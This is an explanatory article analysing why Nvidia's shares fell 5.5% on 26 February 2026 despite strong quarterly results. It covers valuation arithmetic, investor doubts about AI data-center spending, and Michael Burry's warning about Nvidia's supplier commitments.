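# Nvidia's share price fall of 26 February 2026 and the AI fears in financial markets that month

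## What Nvidia sells and why a share can fall on good results

On 25 February 2026 Nvidia, the American chip designer and at the time the world's most valuable company, reported quarterly revenue of $68.1 billion, up 73% on a year earlier and more than analysts had forecast. The next day its shares fell 5.5%, their worst day since the previous April. Reporters attributed the fall to doubts that Nvidia's customers could keep spending so heavily on data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). Earlier that month, fear of AI had already driven down the shares of software companies, lenders, insurance brokers and freight firms.

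### The business

Nvidia became known for graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that draw the images in video games by doing many calculations in parallel. Training and running AI models takes the same kind of arithmetic, and AI now brings in nearly all of Nvidia's revenue. Much of what the company sells today is large systems built from many chips. One of these, in the Blackwell line launched in 2024, is liquid-cooled and joins 72 GPUs to 36 general-purpose processors. Nvidia also sells the networking equipment that connects these systems and supplies CUDA, the software platform developers use to program them. It owns no chip factories, so TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung make its chips, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply the memory.

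Data centers brought in $62.3 billion of the $68.1 billion, about 91%. According to Nvidia's figures, the share was 78% in the year that ended in January 2024 and 93% in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Gaming, the next largest line, brought in $3.7 billion in the quarter reported in February. A 6% drop in data center sales would cost the company about as much revenue as losing its whole gaming business.

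The buyers are cloud providers, which rent out computing power, along with AI developers, ordinary companies and governments. The largest builders of data centers are called hyperscalers, which here means Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta (Fortune (2026) also counts Oracle). Hyperscalers accounted for slightly over half of data center revenue, according to the finance chief's commentary on the results (NVIDIA, 2026). One direct customer accounted for 22% of the year's revenue and another for 14%, but direct customers include manufacturers that assemble servers for others (NVIDIA annual report, 2026). Customers headquartered in Taiwan bought $42.3 billion worth, and Nvidia estimates that 76% of their data center purchases were for end users in the United States and Europe.

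Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ended on 25 January 2026, and the results of 25 February covered its fourth quarter, from late October to late January. Fiscal 2027 has an extra week, which makes its fourth quarter 14 weeks long instead of 13. That alone will add about 8% to the quarter's revenue relative to a 13-week quarter.

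### Forecasts, spending and cash

Investors judge results mainly against what they expected. Analysts publish forecasts of what a company will report, and the average of these is the consensus estimate. For Nvidia's quarter, the consensus was $66.21 billion of revenue and $1.53 of profit per share, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia tops Wall Street’s expectations again as data center revenue surges 75%* (2026). Nvidia reported $68.13 billion and $1.76. The profit figure includes gains on investments such as Nvidia's stake in Intel. The company's adjusted figure, which leaves out those gains and the cost of paying staff in shares, was $1.62. That is probably the fairer figure to compare with a forecast, and it is still above $1.53.

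Nvidia's revenue had grown 73% in a year, but it beat the forecast by only 2.9%. A week before the results, analysts were already projecting growth of about 67% (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia Earnings*), and the share price that week reflected this. Bigger surprises have moved the shares more. In February 2024, Nvidia beat the revenue forecast by 8.3% and its shares rose 16.4%. After each of the three reports before February 2026, the shares moved by about 3% or less, and two of those moves were falls.

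Guidance is a company's own forecast for the coming quarter or year. Along with its results, Nvidia gave guidance of $78 billion for the next quarter's revenue, plus or minus 2%. Singh (2026) reported in *Nvidia shares fall as investors fret over returns, look past strong results* that the consensus estimate was $72.6 billion. In May, NVIDIA (2026) announced that revenue for the quarter was $81.6 billion, above the top of its guidance range. Managers have a reason to guide low, since investors will hold them to the forecast, and investors know this. A forecast that beats the consensus estimate may therefore be less of a surprise than it looks.

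Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. The buyer pays at once but deducts the cost from profit over the years it uses the asset. A company that pays $100 million for servers and expects them to last five years will typically report $20 million of cost a year. Nvidia, as the seller, books the full $100 million as revenue when the customer takes control of the goods. The hyperscalers had forecast at least $630 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, and Nvidia can report record revenue from that spending years before anybody knows whether the buyers will earn it back.

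Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, so the whole $100 million comes off in the year of purchase. American accounting rules do not define it, according to National Law Review's *Free Cash Flow Under the Microscope* (2026), and companies calculate it differently. For fiscal 2026 Nvidia started from $102.7 billion of cash from operations. It subtracted $6.0 billion for property, equipment and intangible assets and another $0.1 billion of principal payments on such purchases, which left $96.6 billion. It did not subtract the money it spent on stakes in other companies. Nvidia needs little capital expenditure because other firms own the factories and its customers own the data centers.

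Market value is the share price times the number of shares. Nvidia had 24.3 billion shares on 20 February, worth about $4.56 trillion at $187.60, the price Singh gave during trading on the 26th. The earnings multiple is the share price divided by the profit per share expected over the next year. Singh put Nvidia's at 24.5, which implies an expected profit of about $7.66 a share, compared with the $4.90 Nvidia had just reported for fiscal 2026.

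A multiple of 24.5 was low for Nvidia. Roy put its average for the past five and ten years near 36, and the multiple of the American stock market at around 22. Investors were paying only slightly more for a dollar of Nvidia's expected profit than for a dollar of a typical company's, although Nvidia was growing many times faster. Most likely, they did not expect the growth to last.

### How one company moves an index

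The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, weights each company by the market value of its shares available for public trading (S&P Dow Jones Indices, *Index Mathematics Methodology*). A company's effect on the index in a day is roughly its weight times the percentage change in its share price. By Roy's figures, Nvidia made up 7.7% of a large fund that tracks the index, so a 10% move in its shares would move the fund by 0.77%.

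By the same calculation, Nvidia's 5.5% fall on 26 February, at a weight of 7.7%, took about 0.42% off the index, which fell 0.54% in all. AP's *The worst day for Nvidia’s stock since last spring* attributed more than four-fifths of the index's loss to Nvidia. The calculation here gives slightly less, probably because Nvidia's shares had risen since Roy wrote and carried a little more weight. Seven stocks in the index rose for every three that fell.

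In an index that gives all 500 companies the same weight, each counts for 0.2%, and Nvidia's fall would have lowered the index by about a hundredth of one percent. Scheid (2026) reported that by 27 February the equal-weighted version of the S&P 500 had gained more than four times as much since January as the ordinary one, and linked this to unease about an AI bubble. The ten largest companies made up almost 40% of the ordinary index by mid-2025, a concentration last seen in the mid-1960s according to S&P Global's *In the Shadows of Giants*. A reported fall in "the market" on a given day may therefore reflect little more than falls in a few of these companies.

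### The price as a sum of future profits

A share is a claim on the profits a company will make for as long as it exists. Profit that arrives later is worth less today, because the buyer could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime and because the profit may never come. Suppose investors want 10% a year for the wait and the risk. They will then pay $90.91 now for $100 in a year's time, since $90.91 plus 10% is $100, and $82.64 for $100 in two years. Adding up all the years gives the present value of the expected profits:

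value = E₁/(1 + r) + E₂/(1 + r)² + E₃/(1 + r)³ + …

E₁ is the profit expected in the first year, E₂ in the second and so on, and r is the discount rate, here 10%. If the share price were below this value, buyers could earn more than the 10% they want and would bid the price up. If it were above, owners would do better to sell. Strictly, the sum should use the cash that shareholders could take out of the business instead of profit, which is one reason analysts follow free cash flow. The example below assumes that the firm pays out all its profit, so the two are equal.

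Suppose a firm earns $100 a year forever. At a 10% discount rate, those profits are worth $100 / 0.10, or $1,000, today. The first three years contribute about $249 and the later years about $751. The firm then publishes good results, and investors raise their forecast of next year's profit by 5% but lower their forecast for every year after the third by 8%, perhaps because they have begun to wonder how long customers will keep buying.

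| Profits expected in | Value before | Revision | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $90.9 | +5% | $95.5 |
| Years 2 and 3 | $157.8 | none | $157.8 |
| Year 4 onwards | $751.3 | −8% | $691.2 |
| All years | $1,000.0 | −5.6% | $944.4 |

The good news adds about $4.5 and the doubt takes away about $60. The example was designed to give a result close to Nvidia's 5.5% fall, so it is not evidence of what investors were thinking on 26 February. It does show that a small doubt can cancel good news, since cutting the profits after year three by 0.6% would remove the whole gain from next year's 5%.

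Later years matter even more for a growing firm. If profits grow 5% a year for ever, the years after the third make up 87% of the value instead of 75%. By Roy's figures, analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to reach about $332 billion in fiscal 2027 and $425 billion the year after, growth of roughly 55% and then 28%. They had already assumed a marked slowdown, and most of the value of the shares depended on the years beyond that, for which there is much less evidence. A higher discount rate also lowers the value. If investors kept the same profit forecasts but felt less sure of them, and so wanted a return of 10.6% a year instead of 10%, the firm in the example would be worth $943, almost the same fall.

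This can be written as price = multiple × expected profit. In the example, the firm's expected profit rises 5%, from $100 to $105, while its multiple falls 10%, from 10 ($1,000 ÷ $100) to about 9 ($944 ÷ $105). The multiple reflects everything investors believe about the years after the next one, and how sure they are of it.

Nvidia's expected profit and its multiple moved in opposite directions between October 2025 and February 2026. The multiple was 34.6 on 29 October, when Nvidia's market value first reached $5 trillion, and 24.5 on 26 February, by Singh's figure, so investors were paying 29% less for each dollar of expected profit. Dividing market value by the multiple gives the profit that analysts expected over the following year, which rose 29%, from about $145 billion to about $186 billion. Market value fell by about 9%. Some of the rise in expected profit came from the passing of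 time, since "the next year" began four months later in February than in October, but analysts also kept raising their forecasts.

Nobody can observe what investors expect for year four and after, so any fall on good results can be explained by saying that distant expectations dropped. The explanation is more convincing when a company has said something about its future that anyone can check. On 12 February Cisco, which makes networking equipment, fell 12.3% despite beating forecasts for profit and revenue, Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. It had indicated that it might earn less on each dollar of sales in the current quarter. Equinix, which runs data centers, missed forecasts but rose 10.4% the same day because its guidance for 2026 was better than analysts had expected. The fall in AppLovin, an advertising software company, is harder to explain. It beat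 the profit forecast but lost 19.7%. Choe pointed to a general worry that AI may undercut its business, though its chief executive said this worry had little to do with how the company was doing.

### The two fears of February 2026

The spending doubt is the fear that AI will not earn enough to justify the money spent on data centers. If that is right, the hyperscalers and other buyers will eventually cut their capital expenditure, and Nvidia's profits will fall.

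The disruption fear is that AI will take customers or jobs from existing businesses, or force down their prices. Software and insurance shares fell sharply during the month because of this fear, according to S&P Global's *S&P 500 dips 0.9% in February* (2026). The press called the selling of shares thought vulnerable to AI the "AI scare trade".

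## Nvidia's results of 25 February and the fall of 26 February 2026

Nvidia published its results shortly after the American stock market closed on Wednesday 25 February. Revenue, profit and guidance all beat the consensus estimates, but two of the company's smaller businesses missed theirs.

| | Reported | Consensus estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $68.13 billion | $66.21 billion | +2.9% |
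| Data center revenue | $62.3 billion | $60.69 billion | +2.7% |
| Gaming revenue | $3.73 billion | $4.01 billion | −7.0% |
| Workstation graphics revenue | $1.3 billion | $0.76 billion | about +70% |
| Automotive revenue | $0.60 billion | $0.64 billion | −6% |
| Adjusted profit per share | $1.62 | $1.53 | +5.9% |
| Guidance for next quarter's revenue | $78.0 billion | $72.6 billion | +7.4% |

The gaming and automotive forecasts come from Wallstreetcn's *Concerns about AI bubble intensify! NVIDIA's earnings report exceeds expectations* (2026), the guidance forecast from Singh and the others from SiliconANGLE. Data providers average the forecasts of different sets of analysts, so their estimates vary a little, but individual forecasts vary much more. Two days before the results, Otto's *Nvidia earnings preview* (2026) gave a range of $56.9 billion to $62.6 billion for data center revenue,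 so at least one analyst expected more than Nvidia delivered.

Gaming revenue rose 47% from a year earlier but fell 13% from the previous quarter. NVIDIA (2026) attributed the quarterly fall to distributors' inventories settling after strong holiday sales. Colette Kress, the finance chief, warned that tight supply would limit gaming revenue in the next quarter and beyond, because memory chips were scarce and chipmakers were sending them to AI customers first. But gaming missed its forecast by $280 million, about 0.4% of the company's revenue, and workstation graphics beat its forecast by nearly twice that amount. Gaming is therefore unlikely to have caused the 5.5% fall in the share price.

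A one-time tax benefit raised the profit figure. Nvidia's adjusted tax rate for the quarter was 15.4%, and the company expects 17% to 19% in fiscal 2027. At 17%, adjusted profit would have been about $1.59 a share, still well above the forecast.

The guidance assumed no sales of data center computing chips to China. Even the bottom of the range, $76.4 billion, was 5% above the consensus estimate. Kress also expected revenue to grow in every quarter of calendar 2026. She said that combined sales of Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, due later that year, would exceed the $500 billion Nvidia had forecast for 2025 and 2026.

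Some analysts had nevertheless predicted guidance close to $80 billion, according to Wallstreetcn, and investors had learned to expect more revenue than Nvidia forecast. The company had just beaten its own fourth-quarter guidance by about $3 billion (Gerut, 2026, *What AI bubble?*), or roughly 4.8%. Anyone who expected it to beat the $78 billion guidance by the same percentage would have expected nearly $82 billion, which turned out to be almost exactly right. That figure implied quarterly revenue growth of 20%, the same rate as in the quarter just reported.

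### From $195.56 to $184.89

Nvidia's shares closed at a three-month high of $195.56 on Wednesday, up 1.4%, according to Marketlog's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*. They rose another 3.5% in after-hours trading, to about $202, within ten minutes of the publication of Kress's written commentary.

In *Nvidia Earnings*, a live blog by the financial publisher Kiplinger, David Dittman followed the share price through the conference call that began at 5 pm. The shares were up 2.5% when the call opened and 1.7% when the chief executive, Jensen Huang, began to speak. They were up 0.1% half an hour into the call and 0.7% when Huang finished.

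The first question came as the share price's gain shrank from 1.7% to 0.1%. Vivek Arya of Bank of America told Huang that many investors doubted whether the largest cloud companies could raise their capital expenditure again in 2027, after spending close to $700 billion in 2026, according to the transcript of NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Huang said he was confident their cash flow would grow. He also defended Nvidia's investments in other AI companies during the same drop, so the timing fits at least two explanations of the fall. The timing is weak evidence for either, because few shares trade at that hour and the price partly recovered before the call ended.

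The next morning, shortly before the market opened, the shares were still up 0.8%. Heavy selling started only with regular trading. Nguyen reported in *Why Nvidia's stock is falling despite a historic earnings beat* that the shares were down more than 4% about an hour after the opening bell. They fell as low as $184.58 and closed at $184.89, almost 9% below Wednesday evening's peak.

Nvidia's shares fell from $195.56 to $184.89, a drop of $10.67, or 5.46%. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) gives the same closing price but a fall of $10.74, or 5.49%, which implies a previous close seven cents higher. Both percentages round to the 5.5% that most reports gave. Multiplying $10.67 by Nvidia's 24.3 billion shares gives a loss of $259 billion in market value, from about $4.75 trillion to $4.49 trillion. This matches the Dow Jones figure in Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia's Market Cap Posts Biggest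 Drop Since March 2025*, and Dittman rounded it to $260 billion.

Reports named three different records for the day, and all three can be true:

- **Worst day since April 2025**, in BNN Bloomberg's *The worst day for Nvidia’s stock since last spring drags Wall Street* (2026). This compares percentage falls from one close to the next. In mid-April 2025 the shares had fallen 7% in a day, after the American government moved to block exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.
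- **Largest intraday fall since 25 November**, in Wallstreetcn. This compares the lowest price of the day with the previous close. On 25 November the shares must have dropped at least as far during the day and then recovered some of the loss.
- **Largest loss of market value since 3 March 2025**, in Yahoo Finance. This compares dollars. Nvidia was worth much less in April 2025, so a fall of 7% then cost shareholders less than 5.5% did in February 2026.

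The loss was also the seventh largest that any American company had suffered in one day, mostly because of Nvidia's size. A 5.5% fall in a company worth $100 billion would have been a loss of $5.5 billion.

### How far the multiple fell

The share price fell while analysts were raising their profit forecasts, so the earnings multiple fell by a larger percentage than the price. Before the results, analysts expected a profit of $7.76 a share for fiscal 2027, according to Trefis' *Nvidia Stock's Cheap 25x Multiple The Loudest Warning Yet?* (2026). That put the multiple at 25.2 at Wednesday's close. With the same forecast, the multiple at Thursday's close would have been 23.8.

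The revenue guidance alone justified a higher earnings forecast, because it was $5.4 billion above the consensus estimate. At a gross margin of 75% (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods) and a tax rate of 18%, the extra revenue would add about 14 cents to earnings per share. The table shows the price-to-earnings multiple if analysts added this amount for one quarter only, and the multiple if they added it for all four.

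| Profit forecast for fiscal 2027 | Multiple at Thursday's close | Change from Wednesday's 25.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $7.76 (unchanged) | 23.8 | −5.5% |
| $7.90 (one better quarter) | 23.4 | −7% |
| $8.30 (four better quarters) | 22.3 | −12% |

These are estimates, and an accounting change makes them harder to compare. From the next quarter, Nvidia deducts the cost of paying staff in shares, about $1.9 billion a quarter, from its adjusted profit. That lowers a year's adjusted profit by around 26 cents a share without changing the business, and forecasts made before and after the announcement may treat it differently. The $7.66 implied by Singh's multiple is lower than any forecast in the table, probably because the data provider had not yet collected the new forecasts.

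The consensus earnings estimate for calendar 2027 was around $10 a share, and Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein told clients that some investors thought $12 or more was possible, according to Nguyen. Thursday's close was 18.5 times the consensus estimate and 15.4 times $12. Buyers at that price either doubted the 2027 forecasts or expected profits to stall soon afterwards.

### How unusual the fall was

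Option prices give a rough measure of the move that traders expected. An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a set date, and it costs more when traders expect larger swings. Analysts can isolate the part of the price due to the results by comparing options that expire soon after the results with longer-dated ones. For Nvidia, this gave an implied move of 5.6% in either direction, the smallest implied move in at least three years, according to Reuters' *Options traders price Nvidia's smallest post‑earnings swing in three years* (2026). That is $10.95 on a share price of $195.56, slightly more than the $10.67 the shares moved.

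ORATS, the data firm that calculated the figure, compared it with an average of 7.6% over the previous twelve quarters in *Is NVDA Earnings Volatility Underpriced?* (2026). It found that Nvidia's actual moves had also clustered near 7.6%. Traders normally expected Nvidia to swing about 1.5 times as much on its results as other large technology companies, but this time they expected slightly less than the average. ORATS suggested that Nvidia's results might have become more predictable, or that options of every kind were already expensive, which makes the extra charge for one event look small.

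E*TRADE's *Following through on the numbers* gives a different average of 5.2%, which covers the reports from August 2022 to May 2025. By either average, a 5.5% move after Nvidia's results was ordinary in size.

It had also become common for Nvidia's shares to fall after its results. The figures below for August 2024 to May 2025 come from Webull's *Nvidia's Earnings on Aug. 27*, and the November 2025 figure comes from Fortune (2025).

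| Results published | Share price the next day |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | −6.4% |
| November 2024 | +0.5% |
| February 2025 | −8.5% |
| May 2025 | +3.3% |
| August 2025 | small fall |
| November 2025 | −3.2% |
| February 2026 | −5.5% |

Nvidia beat the profit forecast by 5% to 9% on each of the first four occasions. The largest fall, in February 2025, came after it beat the forecast by 5%. The fall of February 2026 was the third largest of seven and the largest in a year.

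The losses also tended to last. E*TRADE's *Great (earnings) expectations* (2026) examined 60 Nvidia earnings reports since 2010. The shares were lower five trading days after six of the seven reports from August 2024 to February 2026, and in all six cases they were still below their starting price after 20 days. After the 53 earlier reports, the shares were higher at 20 days 60% of the time, with a median gain of 2.9%. If each report still had a 40% chance of being followed by a 20-day loss, six or more losses in seven reports would happen about 2% of the time.

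The pattern is weaker than that probability suggests, because the broker picked the two-year window after seeing the losses, and some of them coincided with falls in the whole market. The broker argues that after the shares rose about 918% between September 2022 and June 2024, investors expected Nvidia to beat forecasts by a wide margin every time. This explanation is plausible and fits how little the shares gained after Nvidia beat forecasts by 2.9%, but it does not by itself explain why they lost 5.5%.

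### The reported cause and its rivals

Most reports attributed the fall to doubts about customers' future spending. JPMorgan analysts tied it to uncertainty about how fast Nvidia's data center business could grow in 2027, when customers' budgets would already be enormous, according to Singh, Ajmera and Masoni (2026), in *Nvidia shares fall as upbeat forecasts fail to excite investors*. Oreskovic (2026), in *Wall Street’s beef with Nvidia’s blowout earnings*, wrote that the spending has to stop at some point, or at least slow down a lot.

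None of this was new. The hyperscalers had published their budgets weeks earlier, and Joseph Moore, who covers Nvidia at Morgan Stanley, counted this as about the fifth time in three years that investors had worried about slowing growth. Investors who held this doubt on Wednesday still pushed the shares to a three-month high, so some other factor must explain why it mattered more on Thursday.

One possible explanation for the fall is that the earnings call disappointed investors. John Belton, a fund manager at Gabelli, had told Kiplinger beforehand that investors mainly wanted to hear about demand in the following year and how long the cycle would last. Nvidia could give guidance for one quarter, and Kress could point to supply secured for shipments in 2027, but they could not tell investors what Microsoft or Amazon would budget for that year. Some shareholders may have been waiting for an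 answer and sold when they did not get one. That would fit JPMorgan's comment that the results had left investors "wanting more", though nobody has shown that disappointed investors were the ones who sold.

Shares in the other large suppliers of AI chips also fell that day, as they should have if investors had come to expect less spending on data centers. AMD, Nvidia's nearest rival in GPUs, lost 3.4%. Broadcom, which helps cloud companies design their own chips, lost 3.2%, as did an index of semiconductor companies that includes Nvidia.

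Those same falls are evidence against competition as the cause. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at eMarketer, told Reuters that Meta was diversifying toward AMD and that the big cloud companies were investing more in their own chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had begun installing thousands of its own. If investors had been selling Nvidia because they expected it to lose orders to AMD and Broadcom, those two should have risen, or at least held steady. More direct evidence came two days earlier, on Tuesday 24 February, when Meta agreed to use up to six gigawatts' worth of AMD's AI chips (orders this large are measured by the electricity the chips draw). AMD was up more than 8% during trading that day, and Nvidia closed 0.7% higher. Competition may well hold down Nvidia's multiple over the years, but it probably contributed little to the fall on the 26th.

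AMD and Broadcom fell about 3.3% on average, so around 60% of Nvidia's loss was common to the big chip designers and the remaining 2.2 percentage points or so were specific to Nvidia. This split is rough, since some investors may have sold AMD only because Nvidia was falling.

Another explanation is that the share price already reflected good results. Investors knew from the hyperscalers' raised budgets that Nvidia's orders were strong, and analysts had raised their profit forecasts for the quarter three times in a month. The shares gained about 3% in the three trading days before the results. Traders who bought ahead of the results and sold afterwards could have reversed that gain, which would account for a little over half of Thursday's fall. But the shares closed about 2.6% below their level of the previous Friday. Good news that investors already expected would give them no reason to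 push the price below that level, unless they had hoped for something better.

Singh's article put a different complaint first, that Nvidia was directing its cash into the AI industry when it could have returned it to shareholders. When asked on the call whether shareholders would get back some of the roughly $100 billion Nvidia was likely to generate that year, Kress said the company wanted to keep investing. Nvidia had returned 43% of its free cash flow over fiscal 2026, but only about 12% in the final quarter, compared with 52% in the same quarter a year earlier. In that quarter it spent about $26 billion on stakes in private companies and on its deal with the chip firm Groq.

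Even if investors decided that Nvidia had wasted the whole $26 billion, the direct loss would be only about 0.5% of its market value. To justify a loss of $259 billion, they would have to expect the company to waste more than two and a half years of cash at the rate of $100 billion a year. Before the results, Belton did not think investors were questioning how Nvidia used its money. The complaint could explain more of the fall if investors suspected that the investments were supporting demand for Nvidia's chips, but it would then be a form of the doubt about spending.

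### A day when software rose

Most American shares rose on Thursday. The equal-weighted S&P 500 gained 0.6%, smaller companies gained 0.5% and financial companies 1.3%. A widely followed fund of software shares, which had lost more than a fifth of its value since the start of the year, rose 2.1%. The losses were concentrated in the largest technology companies. Alphabet fell 1.9%, Tesla 2.1% and Amazon 1.3%. This looks at least partly like investors moving money out of that year's winners and into its losers.

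Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, reported on the same evening as Nvidia. It beat its profit forecast, gave a slightly weak forecast for the year's revenue and announced $50 billion of share buybacks. Its shares fell almost 4% after hours, then closed 4% higher on Thursday. Nvidia's shares did the reverse, rising 3.5% after hours and then closing 5.5% lower. Both companies had reported good results, so the opposite moves suggest a broader cause that morning, probably investors switching from chips to software. Salesforce's buyback also gave investors a reason to buy that Nvidia had just declined to give them, so the comparison slightly supports the complaint about cash.

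The fall in chip shares and rise in software shares would also make sense if investors had become slightly less convinced of AI's power. If AI were less powerful, the hyperscalers would need fewer chips and Salesforce would face weaker competition. Joshua Buchalter of the investment bank TD Cowen had noted that in the weeks before, software shares were oddly priced as if AI would destroy the companies, while chip shares were priced as if demand for the hardware would soon collapse. These outcomes are hard to reconcile, because AI systems that replaced most business software would need a great deal of hardware to run on, though both could happen in turn if AI ruined the software companies and chip buyers then found they had built too much.

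One day of trading is not enough to tell whether investors changed their minds about AI or just swapped expensive shares for cheap ones. Huang also told the broadcaster CNBC that markets were wrong about the threat to software companies, and his remarks alone may have helped those shares.

Two smaller explanations for the fall are weak. Some traders treat a close below a share's average price of the previous 50 trading days as a signal to sell. Nvidia closed below that average, which *Stock Market Update* put at $185.60, but the price had already fallen 5.1% by the time it crossed it. Semafor's *Nvidia stock falls despite strong earnings* (2026) mentioned uncertainty over whether Beijing would let Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but the company's guidance assumed no such sales, so a refusal would not have lowered it.

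Doubt about AI spending is the best explanation for the part of the fall that Nvidia shared with other chip companies. The rise in Nvidia's shares before the results and investors' move into software shares probably explain why the fall came on 26 February. These explanations overlap too much to divide the 5.5% fall among them.

### The analysts who disagreed

Many analysts thought the sellers were wrong. At least twelve raised their price targets on Thursday morning, and the research firm Melius set a target of $380, about double the share price (Duncan, 2026, *How Are Options Traders Playing Nvidia's Post-Earnings Slump?*). Moore called the results historic for a chip company and found the reaction surprising. He accepted that the hyperscalers' free cash flow was under significant pressure, but said demand was shifting from training new AI models to running them for paying users, which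 brings the hyperscalers revenue. Rasgon was not sure what else investors could want to hear.

Paul Meeks of Freedom Capital Markets compared Nvidia with AMD, whose data center business was about one eleventh the size, less profitable and expected to grow more slowly. Yet AMD's multiple was 28.8 and Nvidia's was 24.5. This is a good argument that Nvidia was cheap relative to AMD, but both could still have been too expensive. A small company can also keep growing for years by taking customers from a large one, even if total spending stalls, and Nvidia has few customers left to take.

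Analysts' support for Nvidia was already nearly unanimous before the results, with 60 of the 63 who covered the company rating it a Buy, so their continued enthusiasm on Thursday added little information. Moore had written on 23 February that he expected the shares to rise on good results, but they fell even though the results were good.

Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners had the only Sell rating, with a price target of $140. Before the results, he argued that Nvidia could not beat forecasts by much because TSMC lacked the capacity to make more of its chips, and that competition was forcing Nvidia to rely on various sales mechanisms to win orders. Nvidia's guidance beat the consensus estimate by 7.4%, which counts against the first argument. The second concerns customers' ability to pay without Nvidia's help, which cannot be judged from one quarter's revenue.

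### The price in the following days

On Friday 27 February the shares fell another 4.1%, according to Trading Economics' *US Stocks Close the Week in the Red*, which again cited doubts about AI capital expenditure. They closed at $177.19. Nvidia lost 9.4%, or about $446 billion, over the two days, and more than two-fifths of that loss came after Thursday's 5.5% fall.

Also on Friday, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power from Nvidia's chips, fell 18.6% after disappointing guidance, while Dell, which builds servers with those chips, rose 21.8% on record demand for AI servers and a large buyback. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 2/27/2026* (2026) describes other worries in the wider market, including a bad inflation report and tension between the United States and Iran. Investors also went back to selling companies that they thought AI would harm. Thursday's pattern, in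 which chip stocks fell and software stocks rose, lasted only a day, which suggests that it didn't reflect a settled change of mind about AI.

By the start of March the shares were back at $182.48, and on 30 March they reached their low for the first half of the year, $165.17, according to ConvexTrade's *Nvidia (NVDA) in 2026*. That was 16% below the price before the results. Much of the decline came while the whole market was falling after the United States and Israel began military campaigns against Iran, so it is weak evidence about Nvidia's customers. At the end of April the shares stood at $199.57, above their close of 25 February, and on 14 May they set a record of $235.74, six days before Nvidia next reported results.

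## Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and investments in customers

On 26 February, as Nvidia's shares fell, the investor Michael Burry published a warning about how much the company had promised to buy from its suppliers. Burry is famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, as told in the book and film *The Big Short*. Gotrade News' *Michael Burry Flags Nvidia's Growing Risk After Earnings Beat* gives the post's title, "Nvidia Ratchets Up the Risk", and traces its main figure to Nvidia's new annual report. Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia’s ‘Purchase Commitments’ Akin To Cisco* (2026) appeared at 11:35 a.m. New York time, when the shares were already down about 5%, so the warning probably added to the selling more than it started it.

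Wallstreetcn reported that other critics objected to Nvidia investing in companies that buy its chips, because this could make demand look stronger than it is. Both complaints concern the risk that, if customers cut back, Nvidia would lose sales and also some of the money it had committed in the belief that they would keep buying.

### Orders placed with suppliers

Nvidia has to reserve factory capacity and order memory long before it sells a finished system. Its supply commitments, which are what it has agreed to buy but not yet received, were $95.2 billion on 25 January 2026, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results*, which lists the $21.4 billion of inventory separately. That was up 89% from $50.3 billion three months earlier, a figure given in the October commentary that Boardroom Alpha reproduces. Revenue rose 20% in the same quarter.

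Burry compared the $95.2 billion with $16.1 billion a year earlier, almost a sixfold increase. The earlier figure is doubtful, because a series from the research firm Bernstein, reproduced by longform.social, gives $45.1 billion for the same date. The two figures must measure different things. The quarterly figures are a safer guide. Alpha Spread reports a 63% rise in the quarter to October 2025, which implies about $31 billion in July. On that basis, the commitments roughly tripled in six months.

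The table compares Nvidia's commitments to suppliers with its cost of revenue, which is what it spent on the goods it sold in each quarter. The last column is roughly the number of quarters the orders would last if sales stayed level. The figures for April and July come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, and the $390 billion figure comes from Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

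| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Cost of revenue in the quarter | Quarters of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $15.2 billion | 3.3 |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $17.0 billion | 5.6 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $20.5 billion | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24.1 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | about $29.2 billion | 13.4 |

Burry argued that Nvidia could not cancel these contracts and would have to pay even if demand weakened. He compared them with Cisco's commitments at the end of the dot-com boom and thought Nvidia had created the risk itself rather than facing temporary outside pressure, according to Barchart. Cisco, which was briefly the world's most valuable company in 2000, had ordered parts heavily during a shortage. Its customers stopped buying early in 2001, and it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory. Burry had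 likened Nvidia to Cisco three months earlier, in Fortune's *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent* (2025).

The evening before Burry's post, Kress told analysts that Nvidia had inventory and supply commitments in place to meet future demand, including shipments into 2027. In her written commentary, she said that Nvidia had secured supply for longer than "the next several quarters". The orders can be read as evidence of strong demand, because managers who talk to customers every week would not otherwise have placed them. But Cisco's managers talked to their customers too, so the orders are some evidence of demand but do not guarantee it.

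If costs had stayed at January's pace, the orders would have lasted 17 months, but if costs grew 20% a quarter, as revenue had just done, Nvidia would use them up in less than a year. The outcome was close to the second case. Cost of revenue over the next three quarters came to about $74 billion, more than three-quarters of the $95.2 billion in orders, and Nvidia had to order far more.

### If orders fall

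Nvidia's contracts are probably less rigid than Burry suggested, but how much less is unknown. According to Nvidia's quarterly report for July 2026, suppliers buy materials to meet criteria that Nvidia sets, and in some cases Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust an agreement before it places a firm order. Nvidia warns that changes may bring additional costs.

Nvidia suffered such losses when the United States moved to block H20 exports in April 2025, leaving the company with chips it could not sell and parts it had promised to buy. It took a charge of $4.5 billion that quarter, and its gross margin fell to about 60%. It later recovered $180 million, or 4% of the charge. In the first half of fiscal 2026 it charged $3.1 billion for purchase obligations in excess of its needs, most of them presumably for the H20.

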